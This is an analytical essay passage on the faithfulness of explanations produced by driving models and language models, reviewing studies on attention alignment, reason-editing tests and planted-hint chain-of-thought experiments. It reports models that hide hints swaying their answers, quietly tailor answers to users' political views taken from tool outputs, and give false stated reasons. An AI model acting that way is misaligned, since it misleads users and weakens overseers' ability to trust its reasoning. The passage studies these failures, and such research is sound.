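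Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons are rationalizations, because they come from observers rather than the drivers. They add that nobody can collect human explanations of what a network controller was "thinking". The text generator therefore learns what people say about other people's driving and applies it to a network's driving.

Someone who knew only what the car did, such as slow down, could also come fairly close to some of these reasons without seeing the road. In 165 clips, two annotators described the action in identical words, and their reasons scored 201 on CIDEr, a measure of how similar two texts are. Reasons from different videos showing the same action still scored 137 when compared with each other.

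The controller divides each image into a grid of 240 regions and describes each region i with a list of 64 numbers, xᵢ. It gives the regions attention weights αᵢ that add up to 1, and bases its output on the weighted sum

y = Σ αᵢxᵢ.

From this sum and some other information, it predicts the car's acceleration and change of course. Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and then froze it, so the text can't influence the driving. They compared three ways to generate the text:

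- The unaligned generator chooses its own regions to attend to. Kim and colleagues call its texts rationalizations.
- The weakly aligned generator also has its own attention, but training penalizes it for departing from the controller's. The penalty is Σ αᵢ(log αᵢ − log α′ᵢ), where α′ᵢ is the generator's weight for region i, and it is zero when the two sets of weights match.
- The strongly aligned generator uses the controller's weighted sums directly.

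All three also receive the acceleration and change of course that the controller predicted. The table shows how closely their reasons matched the annotators', as scored by a version of CIDEr, and how often at least two of three human judges rated a reason correct in a sample of 250 clips. The "focused" column and the judges' ratings of the aligned generators were obtained with a version of the controller that concentrates its attention on fewer regions.

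| Text generator | Similarity, ordinary controller | Similarity, focused controller | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 62.0 | not reported | 64.0% |
| Strongly aligned | 62.2 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weakly aligned | 64.2 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that alignment generally improves the explanations. But in the only like-for-like comparison, which uses the ordinary controller, strong alignment made almost no difference and weak alignment made a small one. Much of the remaining gain seems to come from the more focused attention, which also made the driving slightly worse, raising the average acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared. In the human ratings, the weakly aligned generator did better than the unaligned one by only five clips out of 250, and the strongly aligned one did worse by four. These differences could easily be due to chance.

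Neither measure tests whether an explanation is true of the controller. The car in each video had a human driver, and both annotators and judges assessed reasons for what that car did. If the controller had predicted braking because of a shadow on the road, the right explanation, "because of a shadow", would probably have received a poor score, while "because the light is red" would have scored well if the light was red. Kim and colleagues say that alignment makes the explanations more plausible from a human perspective, and their results can't support more than that.

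Alignment can still prevent some mistakes. In one clip, the controller attended to the vehicle in front, and the aligned generators wrote that the car in front was moving slowly. The unaligned generator missed that vehicle and wrote that the car was turning right.

But two networks can attend to the same region and respond to different things in it. Suppose one region contains a red traffic light and a truck's brake lights, and both the controller and the text generator give it all their attention, so the penalty is zero. The controller might use a number in xᵢ that tracks the brake lights, while the generator uses another that tracks the traffic light and writes "because the light is red". If an engineer edited the image to turn the traffic light green, the generator would write a different explanation even though the car would still brake in the same way.

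A region can also receive attention without affecting the decision. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work that tested which attended regions had an effect and removed about 60% of the strongly attended pixels as a result. They left this filtering for future work. It would direct the text generator to more relevant regions, but it still wouldn't determine which feature of a region the text should mention.

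Attention maps can also leave out causes. The controller calculates its attention weights from the whole image, so regions outside the attended area could still affect the output by shifting attention elsewhere, although Kim and colleagues write that they can't. The controller also receives the car's recent motion and navigational information, which don't appear on the map. In a simpler controller without attention, adding this information and three more video frames cut the average error in course from 12.1 to 6.7 degrees. The car's speed may therefore be an important cause of some decisions, and aligning attention does nothing to make the text generator mention it.

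Kim and colleagues don't report editing the named object out of any video to see whether the controller's prediction changed.

Later datasets described more of the scene. According to *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, BDD-OIA focused on complicated scenes and annotated the objects that influence the driving decision, and BDD-3AA added outlines of objects. In one evaluation, people found explanations that pointed to objects more persuasive than those that pointed to pixels, and adding text increased trust. These improvements may help people see what a text refers to, but persuasiveness again measures plausibility.

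The systems of 2017 to 2019 are now mainly of historical interest. Large language models can write fluent reasons without specially collected remarks, and vision-language-action (VLA) models for driving can produce both a reason and a planned path. But language models also learn from what people have written, so a reason that sounds familiar may still not be the machine's actual reason for its decision.

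### People also make up reasons

Ehsan and colleagues defended rationalization in 2017 by comparing it to human conversation. They claimed that people sometimes lack conscious access to the reasons for their behaviour and invent plausible ones when pressed, but that listeners still accept these as some insight into the speaker's mind. The paper cites no psychological research for this, although much relevant research exists.

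The best-known work is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all said no when the researchers asked whether it had influenced them.

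Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's accounts of what had influenced them with the guesses of observers who knew only a description of the situation. The accounts and guesses were often very similar, and often wrong in the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own behaviour frequently rely on common beliefs about causes rather than observing their own mental processes. A network trained on people's remarks similarly produces the reason people usually give for such an action.

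Critics thought Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that the pair expected participants to notice effects that appear only when researchers compare groups treated differently. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people report their thoughts much more accurately while doing a task than when asked later why they did it. If so, the Frogger players' remarks may often have been right about their own moves, since they spoke during the game or just after each move. The remarks become unreliable when a network applies them to an agent that plays differently.

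Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) questioned the stockings study. Position may have affected choices only indirectly, for instance through the order in which shoppers examined the stockings. A shopper who said the last pair seemed better made might then have been right about the immediate cause of her choice and unaware only of what caused that impression. Similarly, the red light in the earlier example explained why the line of cars stopped, but not what in the camera image made the agent brake.

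In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of these switches. When they missed a switch, they often gave reasons without hesitation, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had.

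These explanations aren't factive because, unusually, the explanandum is false: the participant never chose that face. The experiment shows that people can give fluent reasons for a decision they didn't make. It provides less evidence about how often they are wrong about decisions they did make, since people's choices are rarely switched without their knowledge in everyday life. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the procedure with an interviewer who helped some participants recall in detail how they had chosen, and those participants detected 80% of the switches. People may therefore have more access to their decisions than their first answer suggests.

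The comparison with people supports part of Ehsan's defence. A speaker can give a convincing reason without knowing the real one, and we don't usually consider such conversations worthless. The comparison also shows why fluency is poor evidence of truth, in people as well as in machines. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), doubts that people's explanations of their actions clarify how their brains work. If he is right, the fact that people also rationalize is no reason to think that a machine's rationalizations describe how it works.

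The comparison is weakest on the claim that made-up reasons are still informative. Common beliefs about why people act are often correct because they come from living with other people, so someone who uses them to guess at her own motives will often guess right. The Frogger network's explanations are based on the same beliefs, but they describe an agent that may have learned to play by quite different means.

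People's stated reasons can also affect what they do next. Johansson, Hall and colleagues later found that participants came to prefer faces they had been led to believe they had chosen, so an account that was false when someone gave it can become a better guide to their later choices. The Frogger network sends its text to the screen, not to the agent, so the text can't make the agent's later moves fit the stated reason.

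Researchers could test whether an agent's rationalizations are informative by asking people to predict its moves on new boards, including some with the car named in an earlier rationale removed. They could then compare the predictions of people who had read the rationales with those of people who had only watched the agent play. Both Frogger studies asked participants for ratings and preferences, but neither asked them to predict a move.

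## Driving models that write a reason before they steer

The text generator that Kim and colleagues built in 2018 described decisions that a separate network had already made. A driving vision-language-action model (VLA) writes its reason first and then plans a path for the car. The planner usually has access to this text, so the text may influence the driving. But in experiments since 2025, changing the text has usually moved the path only a little, so the text can't be assumed to record how the decision was made. Some of the experiments also found false reasons, but the small effect on the path doesn't by itself show that a reason is false.

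### From camera images to a path

A driving VLA starts with an input x, which consists of camera images, the car's recent motion, and often a route instruction such as "turn left". It writes a text c and then produces a path a, a list of points for the car to follow over the next few seconds. In symbols,

c ~ p(c | x), then a ~ p(a | c, x).

The model samples the text from a probability distribution that depends on the input, then samples the path from a distribution that can depend on both the text and the input.

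*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA driving system in which a vision-language model reads the images and recent motion and writes a short reason, and then a second component, the action expert, produces 64 points covering about six seconds of driving. NVIDIA lists "better interpretability via human-readable decision rationales" among the advantages. It also wants the reasoning to be "a functional component" that improves the driving, and reports up to 12% better planning accuracy on challenging cases than a model that produced only paths. That gain suggests the reasoning is useful, but the reasoning could still be untrue. Learning to write about pedestrians, for instance, might help a network notice them even if the path never depended on the sentences.

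NVIDIA found that earlier datasets often cited things that hardly bear on a driving decision, such as sunny weather, or events that came later in the video. In Chain of Causation, NVIDIA's dataset for training the model, people and labelling software first mark the moment of a decision, then note the factors visible before that moment, choose the decision from a fixed list, and combine these into a sentence. This should produce better reasons, but they are still reasons for recorded drives, as in BDD-X. The labels don't depend on how the model itself plans a path, so NVIDIA adds a later round of training that rewards the model when its text and path agree.

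Suppose such a model writes "slowing for the pedestrian" and the car slows. The formula p(a | c, x) doesn't establish whether the path depends on the sentence or on the pedestrian. It allows the path a to depend on the text c, but it can also equal p(a | x), in which case the model ignores the text. Training could easily lead to that, because the model computes the text from x, so the text adds no information about the scene beyond what is already in x.

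### Leaving out the images or the reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, leaving something out of each. They took about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives, and had GPT-4.1 write the reasoning. GPT-4.1 could see the path the human driver went on to take, so it was explaining a known outcome. They tested each version on 200 scenarios of each of 14 types. The table gives scores out of 100 for three seconds of driving, first against recorded drives and then in simulation.

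| What the version used | Recorded drives | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, motion and route | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning made no real difference, nor did removing both the reasoning and the images. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product and that the path comes mostly from the car's motion and route. They found much the same with a LLaVA model and with Omnidrive, an existing driving model.

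This comparison is weaker than it looks. A model that never learned to write reasons may have learned another way to plan, so its performance is little evidence of whether a model that writes reasons uses them. The test also seems too easy. If a model without cameras scores above 92, three seconds of nuPlan driving can mostly be predicted from the car's speed and heading, and good reasoning can't improve the score much.

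Song and colleagues also tested the finished model by replacing the decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scenario. Its simulation score fell from 92.38 to 92.17. A car that obeyed the new decisions would surely have scored much lower, though the path may still have followed the rest of the text, which the researchers left unchanged. (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, write that this study didn't edit a fixed model's reasoning, but it did so in this one test.)

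Two other tests give stronger evidence against the stated reasons. In one, replacing the images with those of a contradictory scene left the simulation score at 92.27. If the path hardly depends on the images, an explanation that attributes it to something in them is wrong about why the model chose that path, even if it describes the street correctly.

In the other test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right, and kept the images the same. The model's planned path switched sides, so the motion history had determined its direction. But in every output they inspected from one version of the model, the text still gave a reason for turning to the side that fitted the images, even though the model now planned to go the other way.

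Song and colleagues also found that while the model produced the path, 19% of its attention in the final layer went to its own reasoning, 27% to motion and route, and less than 2% to the images. The 19% is weaker evidence than the replacement tests of whether the model used its reasoning, because attention is a poor guide to what affects an output, as it was in Kim and colleagues' controller.

### Editing the model's own words

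Manalu and colleagues tested four driving VLAs in the form their developers had released: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited text and the original images. They made five kinds of edit:

- **Rewrite:** a language model changes the stated decision to a different one.
- **Negate:** a fixed template reverses the decision.
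- **Swap:** a decision from another scene replaces the original.
- **Filler:** meaningless characters of the same length replace the text.
- **Delete:** the text disappears altogether.

A path can shift slightly after any change of wording, even one that keeps the meaning. The researchers therefore also had a language model paraphrase each text, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. Let a₀ be the path from the original text, a_T the path after edit T, and a_P the path after the paraphrase. If D is the average distance in metres between matching points on two paths, the effect of the edit is

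Δ_T = D(a_T, a₀) − D(a_P, a₀).

Suppose a model writes that it is nudging left around a truck stopped on the right, and a rewrite swaps left and right. At three points along the path, the rewrite moves the car by 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4 metres, an average of 0.8. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning moves it by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres, an average of 0.2. The changed meaning therefore accounts for 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 metres of the average shift.

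The table gives the average results in metres. DriveLM supplied 799 scenes and PhysicalAI-AV 349. The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model and scenes | Rewrite | Negate | Swap | Filler | Delete | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
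| ORION, DriveLM | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3.28 |

The presence of a text affected AutoVLA's and ORION's plans more than its content did. These models always write something before they plan, so leaving the text empty may disrupt their planning simply because the input is unfamiliar, much as a blurred patch can disrupt a network that was never trained on one.

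Alpamayo-1.5 did the opposite. Deleting its text moved the path only about half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did, but changing the decision stated in it moved the path by about half a metre or more. This is probably because the images already give the path planner the information a correct text contains. Deleting the text would then remove no information, while a wrong text would add new information that changes the path.

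Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and path weak, because even the largest effect, 0.64 metres, is only about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. A better measure would be how often the path changed in the way the edited text described. Distance doesn't show whether the path moved in the right direction, and the distance to expect depends on the edit. A car that fully followed a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right" might move by only a metre or so, while a change from "stop" to "accelerate" could move it by tens of metres. The averages don't separate these cases.

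### In sequence or in parallel

A smaller test of the same kind, in *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), gave a starker result. The researchers took one scene in which a car accelerates through a green light, and replaced each model's reasoning with five rationales in turn. In one, a pedestrian was approaching the crosswalk, and in another, the light had turned red and the car had to brake. The other three called for accelerating, turning left and turning right. The models were two driving VLAs, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, and two general vision-language models. As long as the models could see the images, the rationales had no visible effect on any of the paths. Alpamayo-1.5 never responded to them, but OpenREAD began to respond when the researchers hid the images, and responded more when they also hid the car's motion.

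Chembu and colleagues conclude that current driving vision-language-action models (VLAs) produce language "in parallel with, rather than upstream of, trajectory generation". But Manalu and colleagues write that all four of their models condition the trajectory on the reasoning. NVIDIA similarly describes Alpamayo-R1 as a sequence in which each part depends on everything before it.

NVIDIA and Manalu and colleagues describe how the components connect, and in Alpamayo the text does come before the path and feed into it. Chembu and colleagues infer from the models' behavior in one scene that text and path are produced "in parallel". Both descriptions could fit the same model, because text can feed into the path and have almost no effect on it. But "in parallel" is wrong as a general description of how driving VLAs are designed.

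Manalu and colleagues left Omnidrive out of their study because its path planner doesn't take the model's written reasoning as input. ORION falls between Omnidrive and models whose planners do use the text, since its planner receives numbers computed by the language model instead of the words themselves. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, that a text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

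The results for Alpamayo-1.5 still disagree. It did not respond to any rationale in Chembu and colleagues' scene, but it did respond to changed decisions across Manalu and colleagues' 349 scenes. Manalu and colleagues' study deserves more weight because it is larger and because they checked their method by putting each model's own text back in and generating the path again. Chembu and colleagues' result is odd because the model didn't respond even when the rationale was the only input left. Perhaps the new text never reached the model's action expert, or the scene was unusual.

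### Why a weak effect doesn't make a reason false

A text can report the cause of an action without being a cause itself, whether the model writes it before or after acting. If a model brakes for a pedestrian it detects directly in the images, "slowing for the pedestrian" is true even if the car would still brake the same way after the sentence was edited.

A weak link between the written reason and the car's path can even be desirable. If a model mistakenly writes that the road is clear while its cameras show a pedestrian, it's safer for the path to follow the cameras, because a car that always followed its own text would hit the pedestrian.

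Agreement between the text and the path also shows little about how much the path depends on the text. Manalu and colleagues took scenes in which the unedited text included a decision to move left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. But replacing the decision with one from another scene moved the path only about a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did. Something in the input, perhaps the route instruction, probably determined both the text and the path.

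The Alpamayo models had the opposite combination. Their paths responded more to edited decisions, but ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance. The measure may understate how well the paths matched the stated decisions. NVIDIA defines a nudge as a small, temporary shift to one side, so a car could nudge left around a truck and still end up farther right because the road curves. A fairer test would compare the path with the centre of the lane at the moment the car passes the truck.

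### Erasing the object the text names

To test whether a stated reason is true, researchers have to change the thing it names. Manalu and colleagues did this with the two Alpamayo models and AutoVLA. They found the object that each model's text gave as its reason, marked it in every camera image, and used image-editing software to replace it with background. The software also removes shadows and reflections, which could otherwise reveal the object. The researchers discarded scenes where traces remained, which left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote a new text and planned a new path from the edited images.

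The new texts stopped mentioning the missing objects, so the models weren't just repeating stock reasons, but their paths didn't always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it was nudging right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. With the truck gone, it wrote that it was nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. Unless something else in the scene would have produced that path without the truck, the truck hadn't affected the path, and the original reason was false. The new text was also wrong, since a path that had supposedly gone right couldn't stay about the same and go left.

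The researchers judged these cases by inspection and don't report how often the path changed. The share of named objects whose removal changes the path would be the most direct measure of how often the stated reasons are true.

Removing an object from the images can change the path because the path planner responds to the edited images directly, or because it responds to the new text the model writes about them. The truth of "because of the truck" doesn't depend on which. An engineer could find out by pairing the edited images with the old text, and the original images with the new text. If only the new text changed the path, the truck affected the driving through what the model wrote about it. Manalu and colleagues didn't test these combinations.

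The method works for trucks and cyclists but not for reasons such as a curve in the road or a speed limit, which can't simply be painted out of the image. It can also miss a cause when another cause would have led to the same decision, as when a car would have stopped for either a pedestrian or a red light.

### Active, dormant and distractor

*CausalDriveBench* applies the idea of removal to everything visible in a scene. Chembu and colleagues sort visible things by their effect on the car's speed, acceleration and heading:

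- An **active** thing is one whose removal over the preceding two seconds would have changed what the car is doing now. A green light is active for a car driving through it.
- A **dormant** thing makes no difference now, but could do so after one realistic change within half a second. A pedestrian waiting beside the crosswalk is dormant, because she could step out.
- A **distractor** is visible but has no plausible way to affect the car at present, like a vehicle parked on the far shoulder.

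These labels separate what is salient from what matters, a distinction the red-light agent's text got wrong. But taken literally, the definition of an active thing excludes any cause that has a backup, meaning another cause that would have led to the same decision.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. Human reviewers corrected the labels for 46% of the scenes, mostly by changing which things counted as causes. Chembu and colleagues used the corrected labels to produce 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. They put the questions to ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models.

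The general model Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest, at 70.6%. Four of the driving models scored below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, although the researchers list its underlying language model as Cosmos-Reason. On average, the driving models did 6.8 percentage points better on questions about active things than on questions about distractors, while the general models did 6.5 points worse. Chembu and colleagues think training on driving teaches models to treat conspicuous things as causes.

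Some of the poor results may come from the answer format. The researchers marked answers wrong if they couldn't parse them, which is apparently why ORION scored zero on the multiple-choice questions. Scores far below chance can also mean that a model tends to give one answer regardless of the question.

More importantly, the labels describe the recorded car's path, not the model's. Suppose a model steers slightly away from a parked van that made no difference to the human driver. The benchmark labels the van a distractor, but "I moved over because of the van" would be true of the model. A high score therefore shows that a model can tell what matters in traffic, which probably helps it write sensible reasons, but it doesn't show that the model steered for those reasons. Across the 13 models, how well they answered had almost no correlation with how closely their paths matched the recorded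 ones.

Chembu and colleagues also asked the models for new paths under changed conditions, for instance if the light were red. Many models gave nearly the same path as before, including ORION in 98.7% of cases. But the images still showed the original scene, so these models may have relied on them more than on the hypothetical sentence. Editing the light in the images would be a fairer test.

### Attempts to tighten the tie

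Most attempts to make the reasons more reliable work by rewarding or checking agreement between the text and the path. NVIDIA's reward for consistency raised agreement by 37%. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to monitor agreement while the car is driving, which is hard because the text describes the scene while the path is a list of coordinates. Such a monitor could detect a car that writes "yielding" and doesn't slow down, but not one that yields to a cyclist and writes that it yielded to a truck.

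*Drive the Thoughts* also describes work by Wu and colleagues on robots that move objects on a table. The robot's software proposes several sequences of actions, simulates the results, and carries out the one that best fits the robot's written plan. The action depends on the text by design, because a different plan could lead to a different choice. But if the plan is wrong about what is on the table, the robot will act on that mistake.

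Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that agreement between the text and the path isn't enough. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before it plans a path. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. They rewarded the driving model for passing these checks as well as for driving accurately.

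On about 20,000 scenarios recorded in Germany, 61.4% of Pinocchio's outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% when training rewarded only the accuracy of the path. The average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Gemini judged the consistency, and the researchers had also used its judgements to train Pinocchio, so part of the gain may reflect a closer fit to Gemini's way of judging.

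Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a fully consistent text can still be a rationalization, because the model may compute the path without using the text. Their standard requires the images to affect the path only through the text. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever its cameras show. An explanation can be true without meeting this standard, since a model that brakes for a pedestrian it detects directly from the images would fail even if its text gave the right reason.

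Foutter and colleagues tested their model by changing its images rather than editing its text. They had Gemini paint hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. This tests sufficiency, whereas Manalu and colleagues' removals test necessity. The Pinocchio-trained model gave both a suitable reason and a matching path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three. All the models missed most of the hazards, possibly because none had seen artificial images in training.

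The best evidence on whether such rewards change how a model uses its text is Manalu and colleagues' comparison of the two Alpamayo models. They report that the models differ only in their final training. The released Alpamayo-R1 learned from examples alone, while Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning, which Chembu and colleagues say rewarded agreement between text and path. Swapping the stated decision moved the path by 0.07 metres in Alpamayo-R1 and 0.48 metres in Alpamayo-1.5, and negating it moved the path by 0.10 and 0.60 metres. The training therefore seems to have made the path more responsive to the text, although this is only one pair of models. Manalu and colleagues give no figures on whether erasing the named objects changes Alpamayo-1.5's path more often than Alpamayo-R1's, which is needed to tell whether the training also made the stated reasons true more often.

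## Reasons a language model writes before it answers or acts

The driving models wrote a reason and then planned a path that hardly depended on it. Language models also write before they answer a question or use a tool, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. It is more likely to affect the model's output than the driving models' sentences were, because on hard problems a model often can't find the answer without it. On easy questions, though, the answer is often fixed long before the text ends. Even when a model works out its answer in the chain of thought, the text can leave out something that changed the answer.

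### How writing can carry a calculation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, it passes the text so far through its layers, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. If x is the question and c₁, …, cₙ are the tokens of the chain of thought c, then

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(cₙ | x, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁).

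The model then draws its answer y from p(y | x, c).

A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of successive steps in a single pass. Writing gets around this limit by letting later passes use earlier results. In an example from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. A model that has written "24% of 30% is 7.2%" can use that result when it chooses an answer, instead of calculating it in the same pass.

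When a language model writes before it answers, its later computation can use both the words and the numbers that the network computed internally at earlier tokens. These numbers may carry information that the words don't express. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three accounts of why writing helps. The reasoning might happen in the words, it might happen in the internal states while the words express only part of it, or the extra computation might help whatever the words are. Wang thinks the evidence favours the second account as a default assumption, though not for every task. A stated reason could still be true on that account if the words correctly report the reasoning in the internal states.

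### Planting a hint and looking for it in the text

One common test gives the model a cause that the researchers already know about:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, say with B.
2. The researchers ask again and add a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They search the new chain of thought for an acknowledgement of the hint.

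Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, on models that are now obsolete. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they attributed suggested answers to authority figures, or arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the positions of the answers followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested six kinds of hint on models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young.

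Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint about their own supposed earlier answer (35.5%). A model's training method and family predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

These percentages depend heavily on the scoring. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 influenced answers in three ways. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of cases, and adding language models as judges raised this to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet, counted only cases where the hint played a real part in the written reasoning, which came to 69.7%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the last two methods differed by 30.6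 percentage points. The difference between the 39% from 2025 and the 89.9% from 2026 is therefore not enough to conclude that models became more open about their reasons.

The stricter standard seems closer to what an explanation requires. Suppose a model writes, "The professor favours C, but I'll work it out for myself," goes through some chemistry and answers C. A search for the word "professor" would count this as acknowledging the professor's influence. But if the model would have answered B without the professor's opinion, it has mentioned the cause of its answer while denying that the opinion had any effect.

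People who read only the final answer are less likely to see the hint mentioned. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words related to the hint in both the chain of thought and the final answer. In cases where the hint influenced the model, these words appeared only in the chain of thought 55.4% of the time, in both 32.4%, and in neither 11.8%. The search probably overstates how often chains of thought acknowledge hints, because it counted ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can turn up for other reasons in a text of several thousand tokens.

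### Hints that arrive through a tool

The emails, files and search results an agent reads can also sway it, as a hint in the question does. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue to the user's political views appears, with the same wording, in either the user's message or a tool's output. The cue is either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as a chain of emails, from which the model has to infer them.

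The researchers didn't count a mere mention of the cue. They checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those with a stated decision, then the share that follow it silently is

F × (1 − V).

With F = 0.5 and V = 0.6, for example, one answer in five follows the preference without any record of the decision.

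All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than from a message. The difference in V ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also stated the decision less often when given raw material than when given summaries. They could generally understand the cues, since each of the 11 models asked directly identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time. Asking models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools in only seven models. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07. A second judge found more stated decisions for every model but reproduced the main findings.

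There are two reasons for caution. The researchers wrote the tool call themselves, so the models were continuing a transcript and hadn't chosen to look anything up. Also, an answer on the side the cue favoured isn't always due to the cue. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model had already taken a firm position without the cue, but only 43% to 58% of the remaining answers took the favoured side. With only two sides, some of those answers probably matched the cue by chance. In such cases, a chain of thought that recorded no decision to follow the cue would be right.

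### Leaving a cause out and stating a false one

Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to read an ambiguous phrase differently, and this new reading leads it to answer C. A chain of thought that cites the reading gives a true cause but omits an earlier one. Now suppose the opinion alone settled the answer and the model made up the reading to fit. The reading made no difference to the answer, so a chain of thought that cites it as the reason is false. Neither chain of thought mentions the professor, so counting omissions would not distinguish them.

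Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to planted-hint tests because some chains of thought that fail them still affect the answer. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models. When a model switched its answer to the hinted option, its chain of thought didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then applied other tests to those same chains of thought. Replacing one with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one.

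Mediation analysis can separate the two cases better. An experimenter removes the hint from the question and gives the model the chain of thought it wrote when the hint was present. If the model still answers C, the text carried the hint's influence. If it returns to B, the hint worked by another route. Zaman and Srivastava found with this method that chains of thought can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning it. However, if the chain of thought ends with "so the answer is C", the model may only be copying the letter, and the reasons before it may not have affected the answer.

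They also generated 128 chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one out of k would mention the hint. If n of the answers switched to the hinted option and c of those came with a mention, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one model, gemma-3-4b, and the professor hint, this came close to 0.9 with k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that single texts are often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its texts would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, and a user normally reads one text. When the hint was a tag in the question's metadata or a row of black squares, extra samples hardly helped.

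They are still right that a stated reason isn't proven false just because the explanation leaves out another influence. How much the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone studying the chemistry may need only the stated argument, but someone checking whether an agent gives in to authority needs to know about the professor.

### Cutting the reasoning short or altering it

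Lanham and colleagues left the question alone and changed the text. Their results from 2023 are now history, but researchers still use their tests. They took a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks, and altered its chains of thought in four ways:

- They cut the text off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
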